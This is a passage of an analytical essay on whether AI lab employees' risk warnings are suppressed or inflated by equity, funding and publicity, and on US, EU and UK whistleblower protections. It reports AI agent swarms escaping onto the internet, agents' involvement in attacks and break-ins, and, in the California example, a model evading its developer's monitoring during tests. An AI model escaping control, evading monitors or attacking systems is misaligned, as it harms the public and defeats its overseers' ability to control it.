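But people may also speak out at the same time because the same events alarmed them. Coxon told The New York Times that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had added to his concerns. Nine people told the newspaper that employees at three labs had gathered after the attack to discuss what to do. The message "It's what we've all been saying" fits Granovetter's explanation better, since the employees already held the view before Coxon spoke. The message doesn't show whether they had held it for years or only since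 July. Both explanations are probably partly true.

In June 2024, by contrast, former employees spoke first, and few current employees joined them under their own names. No lab leader had endorsed the request, and the companies had something to lose by granting it.

### Incidents that staff didn't reveal

Lab staff who voiced general alarm gave little new information about particular incidents. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* presents the attack on Hugging Face as demonstrating the risks that worried the July signatories. The signatories didn't mention the attack, although OpenAI had admitted its agents' role in it only a week earlier. The hacks that Marks mentioned were also already public.

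A more troubling case came to light in early September. WYSO reports that outside researchers found signs of another swarm of OpenAI agents that, starting in May, had escaped onto the internet and turned a German website into a message board. The researchers wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about the activity and never disclosed it. OpenAI didn't respond to NPR's request for comment.

If they are right, some of OpenAI's staff knew about an escape the public would have wanted to hear about, and apparently none of them revealed it. Their silence is more surprising the more of them knew. Suppose 30 people knew and each decided independently whether to go public. If each had a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that none would is only about 4 percent, so their silence would suggest that something was holding them back. That chance rises to 74 percent if each person had only a 1 percent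 chance of going public. Perhaps only three people knew, or an insider quietly tipped off the researchers. A confidentiality agreement would also explain the silence, even if equity played no part.

Anthropic's models broke into three organisations from as early as April, but Anthropic found out only when it went looking after OpenAI's announcement in July. Its staff couldn't have warned the public before then because they didn't know.

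Current staff also still rarely criticized their own employers openly. According to The New York Times, six people said that AI workers were pressing executives at their companies to pause development, but they did this internally and the newspaper didn't name them. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She urged people who stayed in their jobs to consider how to use their leverage. Because a lab can dismiss one critic much more easily than 200, a group like this could matter more than any individual post.

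### Surveys that compare lab staff with others

A good survey would be better evidence than any of these cases, since people who post on X are unusual. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made the closest attempt in May 2021. He invited 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 (38 percent) replied. Those invited came from his own institute, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university centres and a foundation, and some had recently left OpenAI.

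Bensinger asked how likely each of two problems was to make the future drastically worse than it could have been. The median answer was 20 percent for too little technical safety research and 30 percent for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The questions also covered disasters short of extinction, so the figures aren't comparable with Hubinger's.

The survey can't show whether lab staff give lower estimates. Its 44 replies were spread over seven groups, or about six per group, so one very pessimistic person could move a group's average by ten points. Another 73 people didn't reply. If all of them would have answered below 10 percent, the median for everyone Bensinger invited would have been below 10 percent too. He also ran the survey before ChatGPT was released, when far less money was at stake.

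AI Impacts has surveyed many more people, but its results can't be separated out for lab staff. Its 2022 survey had 738 responses (a response rate of about 17 percent), and its 2023 survey had 2,778 (about 15 percent). In 2022, AI Impacts put the questions about extinction and about loss of control to different random groups of roughly 150 people each, which may be why the narrower event got the higher odds. Both surveys went to researchers who had published at leading conferences. Splitting respondents into academia and industry wouldn't help much, because "industry" includes chipmakers, banks and many other companies that don't train frontier models. Lab researchers who no longer publish would be missing.

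No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have put the same questions to frontier lab staff and comparable outsiders and reported the answers separately. Such a survey would need to ask about criticism of employers as well as general risk, which people already discuss fairly freely. Staff might not trust a promise of anonymity, so the survey could use an old technique in which each person privately tosses a coin, answers yes on heads whatever the truth is, and answers honestly on tails. If the question is "Have you kept a serious safety criticism of your employer from the public this year?", nobody can tell whether someone said yes because it was true or because her coin landed heads.

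The total can still be used to estimate how many employees have held something back. If 260 of 400 employees answer yes, about 200 of those answers will be due to the coin. The other 60 must come from the roughly 200 employees who answered honestly, so about 30 percent of the staff have held something back. Because the coin adds noise, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 39 percent. Even this rough estimate would be much better than any that exists now.

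## Pressures that push risk claims upward

Some critics think that people who warn about AI gain from sounding alarmed, and that this biases their claims upward. If so, researchers' public statements could overstate the danger they privately believe in, and readers who raise their own risk estimates to correct for insiders' jobs and equity would make the error larger.

### Danger as a selling point

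On one version of this view, warnings about AI also advertise it, because a system capable of outwitting humanity would also be capable of routine office work. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue agents generate press and impress potential investors, and that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. On a podcast in May 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accepted that loss of control and job losses were legitimate worries but said that Anthropic kept announcing the most sensational version of them, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In October 2026, with the share offering weeks away, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach", according to Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes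 on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (2026).

The theory fits Mythos Preview best. Anthropic said in spring 2026 that this model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and at first gave it only to selected partners, including the government. The same claim that would warn a security official might persuade a software company to buy the model. Alberto (2026) argues in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* that the model was also Anthropic's most persuasive tool in lobbying for government oversight. But withholding a finished product costs sales, and the claim could be true even if it was also good publicity.

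Talk of extinction is a much worse advertisement. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about AI wiping out humanity and calls Amodei "deluded". Yet he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The investor Gavin Baker thinks the warnings have helped turn Americans against data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Amodei replied that he talks about risks and benefits about equally, and that the public distrusts companies for other reasons.

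Anthropic's prospectus is also some evidence against the theory. If existential risk impressed investors, the company had good reason to emphasize it there, but Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned it only briefly and played it down.

The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he already worried about an arms race and wanted AI organisations to cooperate. This is strong evidence that he didn't invent the fear to sell anything. It is weaker evidence about emphasis, since a chief executive can sincerely hold a view for 13 years and still choose when to publicise it, and might also use it to flatter his own firm. Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief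 raise alarm* reports that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but that Anthropic was a "more responsible player". General alarm about the industry could be quite good publicity for a company that sells itself as the careful one.

### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Sacks's larger accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", after the company backed SB 53, a California transparency law for AI developers.

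Mandatory audits can burden small developers more than large ones. If an audit costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of its revenue on it, and a startup with $20 million spends half. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contrasts audits with legal liability for harm, which grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more. It notes that Amodei's September essay asked for audits and didn't mention product liability.

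Exempting small companies would remove much of this advantage. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark defended rules with thresholds that protect startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would base audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains. Townhall argues that Meta has the most to lose, but also reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so the company could easily afford an audit. Limits on releasing powerful models openly would hurt Meta far more than an audit would.

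A joint slowdown could let AI labs spend less on racing each other, and a limit that binds everyone could preserve the leaders' lead. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival labs could discuss limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Sacks replied on 13 September that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission, in a post that Townhall reproduced in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He has a point, although neither company can be sure that the other would slow down too. By October, the Trump administration was calling the labs' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

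This gives chief executives a possible motive to sound the alarm, but it gives an ordinary researcher hardly any. An employee with $10 million in shares would gain $100,000 from a law that made the company 1 percent more valuable. If her post warning about risk raised the law's chance of passing by one in 10,000, the post would be worth $10 to her. With so little to gain or lose, it is implausible that she would either sound the alarm to raise the share price or stay quiet to protect it.

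### Trump's question to the executives

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump attacked the warnings on different grounds, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story. He was mocking their business sense, but his question is also a good objection to Sacks. Rules that would ruin the leading labs can't also be their scheme for getting richer, although milder rules might enrich them.

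The executives had already given an answer of sorts over the weekend. Altman wrote that pacing "will be well worth this cost" and that competitive pressure couldn't justify recklessness. Amodei told CBS that he wasn't seeking regulatory capture and that strict rules hurt Anthropic by forcing it to delay finished models, according to Diário de Notícias' *Líder da Anthropic acusa rivais de mentir sobre riscos da IA*. He also said much of the industry had lied for years about the technology's risks, which would mean that commercial pressure had mostly favoured reassurance. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment on Trump's posts when Reporter.gr covered them in *Τραμπ*.

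AI-related shares slipped that Monday, apparently because investors feared lower spending on chips and data centres. This suggests that calling for a slowdown is a costly way for a lab to advertise. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded at the time.

### Grants, fame and respect

Safety nonprofits have a more direct interest in high risk estimates than most lab employees do. If the director of a charity that studies AI takeover concludes that takeover is very unlikely, she may have to tell her donors to put their money elsewhere and her staff to find other jobs. She therefore has a reason to check reassuring papers more carefully than alarming ones, the reverse of Chloe's habit. Selection probably matters even more, because people who put the risk at 0.1 percent rarely start such charities and donors who agree with them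 rarely fund one. This would tilt the field towards high estimates even if no grant had ever changed anyone's mind.

Townhall reports that the first three accounts to amplify Coxon's thread belonged to people whose groups get money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs giving by Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Coxon had a 2022 scholarship from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. The same donors appear repeatedly in this small community, but that doesn't show that money changed what anyone said, because donors look for people who already agree with them.

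It is also unclear whether such money pushes risk claims up or down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that organisation, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Such a tie could lead an evaluator to go easy on Anthropic as easily as to exaggerate the danger. METR's fairly reassuring conclusions about current models also count against the idea that safety groups always exaggerate risk.

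A public resignation can make a researcher famous. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, writes that such exits are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving or for a new startup. He concedes that Sharma, who talked of studying poetry, didn't seem to be promoting anything in the industry. Coxon, who left with no Anthropic shares, told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a good answer to the charge that he was advertising Anthropic, but it doesn't rule out attention as a motive, and his thread had 165 million views by Townhall's count. If he later launches a company or a paid speaking career, critics will have a stronger case that he was promoting himself.

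Respect from colleagues may also reward high estimates. At a dinner of worried researchers, someone who puts the risk at 1 percent may have to defend the figure, while nobody challenges someone who says 30 percent. LeCun comes closest to making this complaint. He told Forlini that people in AI safety usually have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk. He thinks its adherents inside the labs suffer from "paranoia". But he was describing a shared fear, not a reward for high estimates. Forlini also cites a Financial Times report that some staff at the labs and the UK AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. This suggests that their fear is sincere, although a sincere fear can still spread through a group without good evidence.

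Other researchers have described the opposite pressure, a fear of looking alarmist. Both pressures are plausible, since the same researcher may give a higher estimate of risk among friends in the field and a lower one in front of senior engineers. LeCun has his own interests too, since he runs a $3 billion AI company, as Alexander notes.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

If equity discourages researchers from voicing alarm, they should sound more alarmed after they leave and sell their shares. If they voice alarm to advertise their lab, they should instead sound less alarmed, because they no longer have anything to promote.

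| Comparison | If lab ties suppress alarm | If alarm advertises the lab | If safety funding inflates alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person after leaving and selling | More alarmed | Less alarmed | No change, unless she joins a safety group |
| Independent safety groups and lab staff who know as much | Groups more alarmed | Staff more alarmed | Groups more alarmed |
| Lab staff and equally informed people with neither tie | Staff less alarmed | Staff more alarmed | No difference |

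A gap between the risk estimates of lab staff and independent groups could come from bias on either side. If independent groups gave an average risk of 20 percent and lab staff gave 10, critics of the labs would say that equity had lowered the staff's figure, while critics of the safety movement would say that grants had raised the groups' figure. Deciding between these explanations would require estimates from people with similar knowledge but no ties to the labs or to the groups' funders. An estimate of 20 percent from them would suggest that the staff's figure was too low because of their ties to the labs, and an estimate of 10 percent would suggest that grants had raised the groups' figure. Such people are scarce, because most of those who know what lab staff know have either worked for a lab or tested its models.

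Alexander considers it settled that current staff, former staff and people who never worked at a lab are equally alarmed. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The survey is good evidence that the worry isn't confined to people with a commercial motive. But his evidence doesn't show that the three groups worry equally, because the other people he cites are well-known individuals, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Kokotajlo, whom the public hears of partly because they are worried. He also says that Hinton wasn't affiliated with a major AI company, which is true only of the period after Hinton left Google.

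Even a true finding of equal alarm would be ambiguous. The two pressures on lab staff might each have little effect, or they might both be strong and happen to balance.

Most of the evidence on what people say before and after leaving a lab comes from individual cases. Leike's case fits the first hypothesis in his criticism of his lab, but not in his statements about general risk. These before-and-after comparisons are a poor test because growing alarm can lead people to leave.

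A better test would follow employees who sell shares but stay at the lab. Anthropic's lock-up lets staff sell in stages, on dates that don't depend on how worried they are. Someone could record what a few hundred of them say about risk before and after each stage, and compare it with what OpenAI's staff say over the same months, when they have no public market to sell in. If Anthropic's staff became steadily more outspoken relative to OpenAI's, that would probably mean equity had been holding them back. The first sales were only on 19 November 2026, so it is too early for a result.

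### When both pressures act on one researcher

The same researcher can face pressure to play up some risks and play down others. Saying that AI may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity could make her lab look important. Saying that the lab's new model deleted a customer's files and that its monitor missed it would lose sales and invite a lawsuit. Sacks accuses the labs of hype, but he also wrote in his September post that they face "massive product-liability exposure" and that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably.

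Two opposite biases can leave the record wrong even when they are equal in size, because they can affect different claims. Suppose a researcher privately puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 10 percent, and the chance of a serious failure in a new model this year also at 10 percent. In public she says 15 percent for the first and 5 percent for the second. Her errors average out to zero, but both figures are wrong. A customer deciding whether to buy the model needs only the second figure, which is half her private estimate.

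Upward and downward biases may not cancel out, even on a single question. Suppose the field's honest estimate is 10 percent, but half the researchers double it and the other half cut it by 50 percent. The public then hears 20 percent and 5 percent, which average 12.5. Few people hear the average anyway. A senator who listens mainly to campaigners hears 20 percent, while an investor who listens mainly to the labs hears 5 percent.

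Exaggerating risk also can't make up for withheld information. If a lab's staff keep quiet about three accidents out of ten, an exaggerated general warning may bring public concern closer to the right level, but it doesn't explain what went wrong in those three accidents or how to prevent the next one.

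## Contracts, laws and funding rules meant to protect speech

Most American whistleblower law would give little protection to an employee who thinks her lab's new model is dangerous. In the private sector, it mainly protects people who report that their employer has broken the law, and training a model that might escape its developer's control is generally legal. The Right to Warn signatories complained about this gap in 2024. AIWI (2026), a nonprofit that supports lab staff who want to raise concerns, describes the current protection as a patchwork of state laws written for other industries.

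The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when government employees give them. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as the exception. Connecticut has had protections for employees of large frontier developers since 1 October, according to National Law Review's *Data Privacy and AI Regulatory Quick Clicks*.

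Anthropic's staff probably gained some protection when the company listed its shares. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover employees of listed AI companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. An engineer might have a case if Anthropic told investors that a safety system worked and she knew it didn't. Her case would be much weaker if she only feared a catastrophe, because the prospectus warns investors of that risk.

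### A warning in California

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco writes training code for a lab. In tests, she sees the lab's next model evade the company's monitoring system several times, and she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster if the lab releases the model. Her manager disagrees, and the lab has broken no law. She is considering telling a regulator, an outside evaluator or the public.

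California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, and from using contracts to prevent such warnings. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a type listed in the Act, such as a model evading its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

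The engineer's 10 percent may well be enough, since the Act requires the risk to be material, not probable. But some very large harms don't count. If a chatbot's bad advice killed 1,000 people in 1,000 separate cases, no single incident would reach the threshold.

Her bigger problem is that SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and her job is writing training code. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

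"Illusion" is a fair word for her protection but too harsh for that of the safety teams. Korbak, Balesni and Wang worked on safety at OpenAI and probably qualified for protection under SB 53. Under that law, a dismissed employee must show that their warning contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. The employee's lawyers could also demand records of how the lab treated other people who broke the same rule. The three could not rely on their conversations with METR, because an evaluator isn't on the Act's list of recipients. They would need to rely on their warnings to superiors about monitorability, and to show that those warnings concerned a danger on the scale the Act requires.

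The engineer has one other route, because SB 53 prohibits labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If the lab falsely announced that its monitors had caught everything, she could report that as a violation under California's older whistleblower statute, which covers every employee. She could not use this route if the lab had said nothing about its monitors.

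### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the US Congress, would protect safety researchers who report risks. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report any failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, and the danger wouldn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. LawAI, a legal think tank, considers the protection for reporting such dangers the bill's most important feature, because the whistleblower doesn't need to point to a broken law.

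The engineer could tell a regulator, a member of Congress or her superiors. Because the danger must be specific, her 10 percent estimate wouldn't be enough, but a log showing the model getting past its monitor would help a lot. The bill's weakness is that it doesn't define "appropriately". A lab that ran two more tests before overruling her could say that it had responded appropriately.

The bill also covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about Chinese infiltration described this kind of lapse. But the bill might not have protected him, because he sent the memo to board members, and the bill protects internal reports only when they are made to people who work for the employer.

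Under the bill, a whistleblower who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. For many lab employees, pay is the smaller part of what they could lose. Someone on $300,000 a year who waits two years for a ruling would receive $1.2 million in back pay. If she also lost $33 million in unvested shares, the back pay would cover less than 4 percent of her losses. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the bill covers equity, and that a court might treat a private company's shares as too speculative to value. They want Congress to add a sentence that makes equity clawbacks an unlawful form of retaliation. All three support the bill and one of them, Koch, runs AIWI, so they are advocates, but they are right that it would be strange to leave this question to a judge.

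That sentence could change people's decisions even if whistleblowers often lost in court. For the researcher with $2.0 million in the earlier example, a 5 percent chance of losing $1.7 million was as bad as a certain loss of about $181,000. If the law gives her a 50 percent chance of recovering everything, the chance of ending up with only $300,000 falls to 2.5 percent, and the equivalent certain loss falls to about $93,000.

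Sayidali and colleagues open their article with Kokotajlo's choice between his equity and his freedom to speak. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in public. The bill wouldn't protect that, even with the extra sentence, though it would probably have overridden any term that stopped him from going to Congress.

In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators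 blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill may have been one of them.

On 1 December lawmakers were still negotiating over the defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), by Lau, Frame and colleagues. If neither version passes before the current Congress ends in early January, lawmakers will have to reintroduce the protections in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

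### The same warning in Dublin and London

If the engineer worked in Dublin, she would come under the European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects reports of breaches, so she would still face the problem that no law has been broken. She could argue that the directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. She could also argue that ignoring a danger may itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. But the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and her model is unreleased. Her legal position would improve once the model was released, but that would be too late for her warning.

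British law suits a safety researcher better because a worker can make a protected disclosure about a danger to someone's health or safety even if the danger is legal, as long as she reasonably believes the disclosure is in the public interest. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which IBTimes UK cites, would override a clause like Google DeepMind's if the clause barred such a disclosure.

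The Act requires that someone "is likely to be endangered", and an appeal tribunal has read "likely" in this part of the Act as more probable than not. She could still argue that a 10 percent risk of harm meets this test, because release would certainly endanger people even if it probably would not harm them. People on a bridge with a one-in-ten chance of collapsing, for example, are already in danger. No court seems to have decided this for AI.

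British law also protects disclosures to the press or anyone else, but under much stricter conditions. A researcher must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably overall. Normally she must also have told her employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear that doing so would lead to punishment or the destruction of evidence. This last requirement doesn't apply if the failure is "exceptionally serious", and a model that might kill thousands of people would probably qualify. The EU directive protects public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act within three months (six in some cases), if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would be risky or pointless.

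| Regime | Telling a regulator | Telling an outside evaluator | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if her job involves safety risks and she fears a catastrophe | No | No |
| US federal bill, if it passes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No | No |
| EU directive | Only if she can call it a breach of the AI Act | Unclear | Only for a breach, usually after the authorities fail to act |
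| UK Act of 1996 | Yes, if she reasonably believes people are in danger | Possibly, under the strict conditions | Possibly, under the strict conditions |

All four laws give public statements the least protection, because officials can investigate a warning and keep its details secret. But the laws could work perfectly and still leave the public record as mild as before, unless the officials publish what they learn.

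The evaluator column is odder, because the engineer would be safer writing to a senator who doesn't know what a chain of thought is than to METR. METR's staff understand her logs better than almost any official would, and they already handle the labs' secrets. Adding qualified evaluators to the list of recipients would be a small change, and it would have mattered to Korbak.

These laws also protect disclosures of information, so they fit claims about a particular model much better than general risk estimates or criticism of a lab's conduct. A researcher who says that AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, or that her chief executive can't be trusted, has mostly given an opinion. Labs tolerate general estimates, so the researchers who most need protection are those who criticize a lab's conduct, and these laws mostly don't protect them.

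### Promises from the labs

A lab can protect more speech than the law requires. It could remove nondisparagement terms from every contract, including those former staff have already signed, and publish the release. It could also promise never to cancel people's vested shares, or exclude them from a tender offer, for something they said. Such promises would have helped Kokotajlo more than the federal bill would have. The lab would need to put them in signed contracts, since OpenAI's emails and Google's internal announcement left people unsure what they were allowed to do.

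A legislature could require those terms, but existing law on exit agreements is narrow. California requires employers to let departing staff talk about unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment, and to give them at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met this five-day minimum.

Labs can also publish their internal whistleblowing policies. OpenAI did so in October 2024, and AIWI began a campaign in 2025 to get the other leading labs to follow. A published policy lets applicants compare employers and lets outsiders point out when a company breaks its own rules. SB 53 now requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Such a channel is little use when managers already know about a problem and have decided to proceed, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did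 over monitoring during tests.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion" against a decision. A panel reviews it, and the employee can ask for the result to be made public. A lab could handle objections to a release the same way, removing secrets before publishing anything. The employee who objected would then get a written answer, and the public might eventually see it.

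### Funding and access for evaluators

These protections do little for evaluators. The federal bill protects people from an employer that pays them for their work. METR takes no payment from labs, which keeps it independent but probably puts its staff outside the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that even evaluators who work under contract might not be covered. The bill's remedies, such as reinstatement and back pay, also suit employees far better than evaluators, whose main fear is losing access to the next model.

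Pooled funding would separate an evaluator's income from the lab it is testing. A levy of 0.1 percent on a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million a year. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, set up a voluntary pool of a little over $10 million for independent safety research. That is about a seventh of what METR raised in six months of 2026. Who controls the pool matters more than its size. If the labs choose who distributes the money, an evaluator has to stay on good terms with all of them, which could be worse than depending on one.

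Only a law can guarantee access. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to check compliance or investigate serious risks, and it can appoint independent experts to test the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The experts still depend on the Commission for future appointments, but the Commission, unlike a lab, doesn't sell the model. This power may again apply only after release, because a lab can argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it uses only internally.

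Access for testing is still mostly voluntary in the United States. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to give the government's testing centre early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. An executive order in June requested, but didn't require, that developers submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. In the same month, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access for a few weeks, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A government that can impose such controls can put pressure on a lab that refuses a voluntary test, which an independent evaluator can't do.

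Audit requirements would change this more. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. A federal discussion draft published in June 2026 proposed audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules. For a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue, paying the maximum every day for a year would take less than 1 percent of that revenue. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, would require independent verification organisations to review frontier developers. It would also bring the California, New York and Illinois safety laws under federal control, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By the end of November, one of its two authors was reworking it to override only weaker state laws, which could leave Illinois's audits in place.

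The scope of an audit matters as much as the auditor's right to enter. Suppose a lab's safety plan lists five tests, and the lab runs all five. An auditor who checks only compliance with the plan will pass the lab, even if a sixth test would have exposed the flaw the engineer saw. The choice of auditor matters too, because a lab that can pick among ten approved firms can drop a strict one, as the factories in Gujarat could under the old system.

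### Trade secrets and security

Employers object that wider protection for whistleblowers would help thieves and spies. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* treats this as a real trade-off between important disclosures and companies' legitimate interest in secrecy, but also says California's law doesn't go far enough. An engineer's report about a monitor may explain how to defeat it. A claim that a model's reasoning has become harder to read may reveal to a rival how the model works, which was one of the concerns about The Information's article on Astra.

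The objection is weak against reports to officials, who already handle military and commercial secrets. But a 2016 federal statute gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may have to leave out the details that would make the report convincing.

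The case against protecting disclosures is much stronger when they are public, because nobody can undo them. A legislature could protect stating a conclusion without protecting the release of the evidence behind it. An engineer could then say, "I think my employer's next model is unsafe, and my manager overruled me," but couldn't publish the logs. Her statement would be easy to dismiss, and the lab might complain that she had revealed an unannounced model. Still, the statement would give a regulator or journalist a reason to ask for the logs.

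Employers could also worry that an employee who expects to be fired will file a warning first to make herself harder to dismiss, and this probably happens sometimes. The reasonable-belief standard does not protect invented warnings, and a lab with good records can show that it decided to dismiss her before she filed the warning. The difficulty falls mainly on labs that keep poor records or give vague reasons for dismissals.

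### Applicants and sincere believers

The federal bill forbids employers to blacklist current and former staff, but it doesn't cover a fellow who has never worked for a lab. The EU directive also protects people who learn of a breach while applying for a job, and it forbids industry-wide blacklists. Britain bars health service employers from rejecting applicants because they blew the whistle elsewhere. A similar rule for AI labs would be possible, but it would protect disclosures. The fellow in the earlier example deleted a sentence that called a company reckless, which might not count as one. Even if the law protected that sentence, she would struggle to prove that a lab had rejected her because of it.

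Speech protections help even less with motivated belief, since someone like Chloe has no warning to give. But if the engineer had sincerely come to see monitor failures as temporary early problems, an outside audit could still catch the flaw, because the audit doesn't depend on what she believes.
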